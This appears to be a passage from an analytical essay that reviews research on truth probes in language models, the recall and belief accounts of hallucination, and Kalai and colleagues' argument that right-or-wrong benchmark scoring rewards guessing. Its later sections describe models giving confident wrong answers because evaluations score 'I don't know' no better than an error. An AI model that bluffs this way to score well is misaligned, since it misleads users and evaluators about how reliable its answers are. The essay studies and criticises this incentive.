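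One paper's evidence that false statements tend to appear together in real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of the events as certainly not factual, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

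The more interesting part is a toy model. Each training example has four items, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose that an example begins "France, Tokyo, Churchill". A model that spots the mismatch can infer that the last item will be random too, and that it shouldn't bet heavily on "British". When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving from knowing whether an example is truthful is

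H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction of the last item. This comes to a full bit if half the examples are truthful, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. The incentive is small when falsehoods are rare, though it doesn't vanish.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a single-layer model can detect a mismatch between a subject and its attribute. In a simplified version with equal weights, "France" makes the model add a component for Paris, the matching attribute, and subtract one for France. "Paris" makes it add a component for France, the matching subject, and subtract one for Paris, so all four components cancel. After "France, Tokyo", the sum is Paris − France + Japan − Tokyo, and none of the components cancel.

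Next, layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, rescales the activations to a fixed length. If the leftovers have cancelled, the component for "British" makes up a large share of the total and the model predicts it confidently. If they haven't, that share is smaller and the probabilities are more spread out. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true examples from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without the rescaling, no linear probe could do this at the first attribute in this toy model.

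They then trained a small model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples truthful, and saw two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct last attribute even when the example began with a falsehood. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around the same time, the model stopped confidently predicting the correct attribute after a falsehood. The signal took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer, but it still appeared when only one example in a thousand was false. It never appeared in these fully trained models when there were no false examples.

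Real models resemble this only loosely. Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. Early on, the model could complete 24% of the test facts, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true had an AUROC of 0.59. By the end, the figures were 87.5% and 0.83. The truth signal lagged behind memorisation, but the two rose together for much of training, and they found no sign that layer normalisation produced the signal. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes, which seems right.

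The evidence for their prediction about behaviour was stronger. Llama 3 8B assigned roughly 4.5 times less probability to the correct ending of a sentence about which language someone speaks after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers steered the model along the direction from false to true, the probability of the correct word tended to rise, although the false sentences were still in the prompt. The signal therefore affected how the model continued an ordinary sentence, which goes further than changing a TRUE or FALSE label.

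In the toy model, though, the "true" attribute is just the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most examples had paired France with Rome, the same mechanism would have treated Paris as false.

### Which models have a consistent direction

If the signal develops during training, weaker models might lack it or have a poorer version. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested eight Llama models, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For each of six topics, they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, counting the topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

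The two 7-billion-parameter models failed on all six topics. The 13-billion-parameter models and the two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models succeeded on four. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on five, and its instruction-tuned version on all six. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, and that earlier failures on negated sentences were due more to the models than to the probes. The trend is clear, but the bar for success is very low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite being an unreliable detector of truth.

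They also checked whether the probes themselves could produce the signal. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of 1.0 for statements about animals. When the model's parameters were replaced with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The signal therefore comes from what the model learned in training.

How well a single direction captures truth also seems to depend on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examined fourteen small models and found that the more of the facts a model was unable to produce, the less a single truth direction captured of what a full linear probe could read. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction emerges in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning problems, so a probe at one layer can miss a signal that exists at another.

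Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on exam questions, trivia and questions about a supplied passage. On the exam questions, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on exam questions did. This is good evidence that the signal generalises in a fairly capable model.

They used a probe to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, each asked 20 times, and kept only the answers that the probe rated more likely true than false. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe kept 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those were right. Out of 1,000 answers with 447 errors, it would remove about 158 wrong answers and 39 right ones. That makes it useful as a filter, but about 289 errors would remain, more than a third of the answers kept.

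### Whether the signal changes what models write

Bao and colleagues didn't test whether models use the direction, and attempts to steer with similar directions have had mixed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions for particular kinds of truth mostly made a model more truthful, though only slightly on average, and that a general truth direction made it less truthful. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 1.0, but the model made up more answers when the researchers added it. Another direction, which they picked by hand, reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

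*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a plausible reason for such failures. Pushing a model along a single direction can make it refuse, because any model can begin a refusal. But a correct answer requires a particular fact, and pushing the model towards "correct" can't supply a fact it never learned. In that study, pushing along a correctness direction changed only a few borderline answers, and pushing the opposite way had much the same effect.

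These failures count against the idea that adjusting a truth signal makes a model more or less honest. They are weaker evidence that models don't use the signal. In Ravfogel and colleagues' account, the signal classifies the text so far as true or false and changes the model's predictions about what comes next, but it need not influence the first answer. That would also fit the Pluto example, where the model may have detected its mistake only after making it.

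A signal used that way can even work against the truth. After two false sentences, Llama 3 8B became less likely to give the right answer, and steering it towards "true" partly undid the effect. This is evidence against the claim that truth has no effect on what a text predictor writes. But truth affected the output in the way that good imitation requires, as in the astrology forum example, so Hicks and colleagues could still call the model indifferent to truth.

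## The view that the internal signal is recall and not belief

On this view, the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" picked up an association between Volvo and buses, and Gemma had no belief about who makes the B58. Proponents can accept that probes often separate true statements from false ones, but they doubt that the probes detect belief, since a model could recall a familiar association without representing whether it is correct.

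### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe learns to predict the labels in its training data from whatever feature of the activations predicts them best. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth is only one of many features that would predict those labels. They compare the probe to an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel.

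Adding photographs of cows on sand would fix the classifier. The same fix is harder for truth, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. They can't use "We are morally responsible for our choices", or a prediction about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment. Among settled statements, the true ones are nearly always widely believed, found in textbooks and accepted by scientists.

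One of Azaria and Mitchell's science statements was that humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste and touch. Most people would accept this, but humans also sense balance, temperature and the position of their limbs. Suppose a training set has 100 statements, including two popular misconceptions like this one that the researchers have mistakenly labelled as true. Truth and popular belief coincide for the other 98. A probe for popular belief then matches all 100 labels and a probe for truth matches only 98, so training favours the popular-belief probe. If the researchers correct the two labels, training favours the truth probe by the same small margin. On a test set made up entirely of popular misconceptions, the truth probe would score 100% and the popular-belief probe 0%.

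Probes do seem to learn proxies for truth. They often fail on negated sentences, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when they were transferred between two sets of questions about companies' financial filings. In Marks and Tegmark's best result, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers also worked on Spanish vocabulary. This rules out proxies specific to one topic, but the probe could still be tracking whether an informed person would accept a statement, since such a person would accept both correct comparisons and correct translations.

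A probe's answers can also be accurate without matching what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts stock prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle believes the opposite of what the forecaster predicts and buys stocks accordingly.

### Four criteria for a belief

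Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria that an internal signal should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A signal can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the signal is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy can't be enough, because a signal that tracks what is widely believed would also be right on most settled questions.

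Coherence means that the signal is consistent across related statements. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the sentence that joins them with "and" as true. It should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

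Joining statements with "and" would reveal some proxies for truth. Suppose one person believes both A and B, another believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of them believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B", so a signal for majority belief would be incoherent. A signal for "true in the world that textbooks describe" could still be coherent, as long as the textbooks don't contradict each other.

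Uniformity means that the same way of reading the signal works across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a subject they hadn't studied.

Use means that the signal affects the model's output in the way a belief would. In one example, a user is about to go out in the rain and asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief. The test is hard to apply in general because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, and true beliefs are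 useful both for informing people and for deceiving them.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fifth criterion, locality, which says that changing the signal should have little effect on the probabilities of unrelated words. This is sensible because a change that simply disrupts the model would also alter its answers.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against the original four criteria. They trained linear probes on the models' activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were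 especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism (roughly, the view that anything that plays the role of a belief is one).

This is the best evidence so far that the signal resembles belief, but moderate coherence is a weakness, because a signal that changes when a sentence is reworded is partly a response to the wording. The uniformity result also depended on varied training data, so it shows that a shared direction exists but not that a probe trained on one kind of statement will find it. A signal for what textbooks contain could also do well on all four criteria.

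### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more directly, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information about the subject of a question, regardless of whether the answer is true.

Cheang and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model that relies on this association may give his birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu, an error they call an associated hallucination. The same association can also produce a true sentence, such as "Barack Obama taught in the city of Chicago". (The paper's own example uses "studied", which is wrong because Obama taught law in Chicago but went to university elsewhere.) A model that has stored nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may give her birthplace as Portland simply because the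 sentence needs a city. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination.

Their actual data were 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of them correctly. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

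JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is a token's probability before the block, q is its probability afterwards, m is their average, and Σ is the sum over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If the block changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.53, which means the model relied heavily on the name. If the probabilities only move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.014, which means the model hardly relied on the name at all.

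Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as the threshold. They classed errors above it as associated hallucinations (1,406 for Llama) and the rest as unassociated (7,381). They then tested how well several methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama.

| Method | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
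| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the activations for the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every method detected the unassociated hallucinations fairly well and the associated ones poorly. Asking the model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agreed gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones.

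The difference also affected training. The researchers trained one copy of Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. Another copy, trained the same way on associated hallucinations, refused only 33% of new questions of its kind. The first copy refused 28% of the questions behind associated hallucinations and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it had learned to recognise missing knowledge but treated false recall almost the same as correct recall.

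### Whether the sorting produced the result

This experiment is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention from the name, then reported that this attention mattered about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. They acknowledge that the sorting made this result almost certain, but reply that the same pattern appeared when they corrupted the activations for the name and, separately, those at the last token. This is weaker support than they suggest, because attention carries information from the name to the last token, so all three interventions disturb the same route.

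Two of their other checks are more convincing. In the first, which involved no intervention, they measured the overall size of the activations for each name. The size was nearly the same for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations in the middle layers. The second check used Wikipedia page views, which come from outside the model. For the least popular people, 94% of the answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular people, 34% were unassociated hallucinations, 14% were associated ones and 52% were correct. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of the errors about the least popular people and 29% of the errors about the most popular, so the sorting seems to reflect a real difference between errors about obscure people and errors about famous ones.

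The sorting does exaggerate how easy it is to detect unassociated hallucinations. These are by definition errors in which the name had relatively little influence, so a probe can find many of them by detecting weak influence. But the sorting would not stop a probe for truth from detecting associated hallucinations. If the activations clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, a probe could use that distinction however much the name mattered. The low scores in the middle column of the table are therefore the better evidence for the recall view.

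The scores are low, but not all of them are at chance. The best probe's AUROC was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, while the answer's probability and the person's popularity did no better than guessing. The activations therefore held some information about correctness beyond confidence and fame. Each probe learned from only 2,000 examples, so more training data might reveal more. The analysis focused on the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, so it could miss a signal that appears only after the model has written something false, as may have happened in the Pluto example.

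None of these checks addresses the objection that the models were small. Mistral 7B gave similar results (0.63 and 0.92 for the best probe), but it is no larger than Llama 3 8B.

### Larger models and a different way of sorting

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) partly address both problems in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They sorted answers by how often the things named in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, a method that requires no intervention on the model. Their measure divides the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. If a person appears in 100 articles, a city appears in 50, and 30 articles mention both, the overlap is 30/120, or 0.25.

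Every detection method, including linear probes, became worse at spotting false answers from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B as the overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most methods were barely better than guessing. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues could measure only how confident the models said they were and how often they repeated the same answer. Both rose with the overlap. The problem therefore extends to models with more than 7 or 8 billion parameters, although the evidence about activations covers only models with up to 30 billion.

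Overlap on Wikipedia is only a rough measure of what a model has learned to associate, so Wang and colleagues also trained small models on invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detection methods worked well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Stronger links also made the models less likely to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in their training data. Making the models larger, up to a billion parameters, didn't help.

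A simplified version of their theoretical argument explains why confidence fails here. Suppose there are two possible birthplaces, coded as +1 and −1, and 99% of people with a certain surname come from the first. The best prediction from the surname alone is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A model that generalises well will be about that confident for everyone with the surname, including the 1% it gets wrong. A model that only memorised its examples could avoid this, but it would be useless on anything new. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result for certain idealised learners, but it applies to confidence and doesn't prove that a probe must fail.

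*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish language model Bielik, found that the model learns to recognise a person or thing long before it learns reliable facts about them. A detector that responds to familiarity would therefore be most misleading about subjects that a model recognises but has not seen often enough to get right.

### A signal that survives some controls

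Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) offer partial evidence against the recall view in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They added "True" or "False" after three models' own answers to trivia questions, and their probes had to predict whether the added word was correct. Half the answers were right, and "True" followed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer's correctness nor the added word was enough by itself to predict whether that word was correct.

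The probes were trained on only one set of trivia questions, where their AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.76. They scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which was mostly about obscure subjects. They also beat ordinary probes for right and wrong answers in five of the six tests on new data. Some information about correctness therefore carries over between sets of questions, even in models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

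A probe could beat chance in this design without using the model's representation of correctness, although Bhandari and colleagues say it couldn't. If 80% of short answers were right and 80% of long ones were wrong, a probe could predict "appropriate" for short answers with "True" and long answers with "False", and it would be right 80% of the time. It could use familiarity in the same way. A linear probe can't combine the added word with length or familiarity like this by itself, but the best linear probes still reached 0.61 to 0.71 on the original questions, so the models had probably already combined the added word with something about the answer. This might be correctness or successful recall, and the experiment didn't separate associated hallucinations from the rest.

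### False recall and false belief

Another difficulty with the case for recall is that beliefs can be false. Someone who misremembers Obama's birthplace as Chicago believes he was born there, and the memory may feel just like an accurate one. A signal for belief should therefore score many associated hallucinations as true, which is roughly what Cheang and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence that the signal doesn't reliably track truth, but much weaker evidence that it isn't belief.

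A better test would use questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, such as those that produce the errors Kim and Torr call semantic illusions. If the model has the right answer available but gives a strongly associated wrong one, a signal of belief should be stronger for the right answer, while a signal of association strength should be stronger for the wrong one. The Volvo case looks a little like this, because "B58" is also a BMW engine and the probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" higher. But the question contained "Volvo", so recall could explain that ranking too.

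## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

Gemma could have replied "I don't know" to the question about the Volvo B58. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess in such cases because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

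On this view, pretraining leads a model to produce falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. Post-training should then remove them, but developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues start from a simpler task, which is sorting valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this in a crude way. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. The sorter calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Half of the sorter's test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The theorem is

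rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0 and the sorter rejects every date, including the right one, which makes it wrong on half of its test. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

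The factor of 2 comes from the design of the sorting test. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the sorting error rate. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability that they have in the training text. Very little of that probability goes to valid statements, so most of it goes to errors.

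Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much probability overall, scaling down all their probabilities would make it better at predicting text, and training usually makes improvements that simple.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text terribly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, a narrower claim than the common one that language models will always hallucinate.

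Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, summarises the theorem by saying that a model that can't distinguish valid from invalid statements will hallucinate. "Distinguish" here means sorting statements using only the model's output probabilities, so the summary is not a claim about what the model represents. A probe on the activations might do much better than the sorter, as in the Volvo case, so the theorem is compatible with an internal truth signal.

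### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one doesn't help predict another. The theorem uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the training data mention birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two other people once each, in obituaries. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

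The model may well have memorised the two birthdays from the obituaries, but they indicate how many other birthdays it has never seen. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday mentions are one-offs, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model will answer most of these wrongly, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

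The exact bound is somewhat lower. With N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

rate of false output ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but under 8% for a million.

This explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear often in the training data. It doesn't explain why models so often invent references to books and articles, since other texts tend to mention real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be poor at storing such information, and they give a similar explanation for errors in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step,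 could count them. The explanation seems right for the letters, but it makes the theory harder to test, because "a poor model" could explain almost any error that rarity doesn't.

The singleton argument fits unassociated hallucinations, such as the invented birthplace for Brenda Johnston, better than associated ones. Obama's birthplace appears many times in any large collection of text, so rarity can't explain why a model gives it as Chicago.

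### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above 0. A model that guessed 3,650 birthdays it didn't know would get about ten right and outscore a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

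Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score that answer lower than one with factual errors.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
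| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The weakest step in the argument is from how benchmarks score answers to how models behave. Benchmarks usually measure a model without training it, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, accepts that they don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, so the scores still influence the models. The link is more direct when developers also use a benchmark to generate rewards in training, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out. Benchmarks also aren't the only pressure to guess, since the people who rate answers during post-training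 often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to the strongest version of the view, that leaderboards prevent developers from reducing guessing. OpenAI released the model, which declined to answer most of SimpleQA, while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Leaderboards may discourage developers from reducing guesses, though.

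### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

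| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, which the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They would put such questions into the benchmarks that developers already care about, because specialised hallucination tests get little attention. Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution varies. A wrong guess about an acronym is usually harmless, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry can be dangerous. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty chosen, whereas a model given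 the penalty can adjust to it.

GPT-5-mini did adjust to the simplest instruction, which was always to make its best guess. It declined to answer only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether an open rubric would make a method for reducing hallucinations worth adopting. In this method, a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four frontier models they tested, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also gained. Scores also improved with a stated penalty of 0, but in that condition they used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never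 abstained.

The experiment shows that better scoring would reward developers for using such a method, but it doesn't establish the more important claim that models developed under this scoring would hallucinate less.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that follows stated penalties might still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful ones such as "I would guess".

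### What a model needs in order to abstain well

Under the scoring rule, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t, but it may not know that chance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, saying that the incentive doesn't ensure the model knows its "true probability of success".

A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but gets only 60 right would follow the rule at t = 0.75 by answering every question. It would score 60 − 40 × 3 = −60, whereas always abstaining would score 0. Training with penalties might make the model less confident in general, but it can abstain on the 40 questions it gets wrong only if something distinguishes them from the other 60.

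OpenAI replies that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. But OpenAI adds that a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be, which is harder. Associated hallucinations pose a similar problem, and Llama mostly failed to avoid them even after Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse questions that prompt them. The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded therefore depends on the claim that they carry some information about truth, or at least about their own uncertainty.

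This view is also in tension with the claim that models are indifferent to truth, because a student who guesses in an exam may know that the answer is a guess.

### Whether models respond to the penalty

Most of the four frontier models in the Nature experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested other models on other questions and found that the rate of abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure.

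On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Wang and colleagues also applied the scoring rule themselves, discarding each answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they hadn't used in deciding when to answer. But all ten still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining, because they were too often confident and wrong.

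Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of offering an option to abstain. The main tests used twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The wording changed the models' behaviour but the threshold had little effect, so a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is adjusting to the stakes.

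Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by telling each model how likely its answer was to be right. The models' decisions still barely followed the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it. The models did somewhat better when they were given only the numbers, without a question. These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may do better.

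But the view is about what training rewards, so prompting a finished model is not a fair test of all of it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested the view more directly by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that earn rewards. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that changing the reward changes how much models guess.

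Teaching a model to adjust its caution seems harder. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at a new threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. Training on four thresholds instead of two largely fixed this. But at a threshold of 0.75, where both versions had abstained on nearly all questions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question made each version answer over 90%.

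### Who has adopted such scoring

The clearest adopter of the proposal is Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite the preprint as a reason for their benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. They tell models to answer only if confident. Because the penalty is fixed at one point, the benchmark matches the t = 0.5 version of the proposal and doesn't test whether a model can adjust to different penalties. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

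Artificial Analysis later added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index, a headline ranking of models. This is closer to what Kalai and colleagues wanted than another specialised test would be. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get fully right.

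Accuracy has twice the weight, but guessing blindly still doesn't help. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and abstains on the other 40 would gain 0.1 points on the index from one more right answer and lose 0.125 from one wrong answer. An extra guess would raise its expected score only if it had a better than 56% chance of being right.

Developers have started to report similar figures. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues mention, includes a "net score" that also counts a wrong answer as −1. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether developers use such penalties in training.

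Scores have risen a great deal since then. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the benchmark with 13 points, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed two versions of Gemini 4 with hallucination rates of about 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest net score, 67. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between these results. The timing fits the idea that developers respond to what benchmarks reward, but models improved in many other ways at the same time, and nobody has isolated the effect of the scoring.

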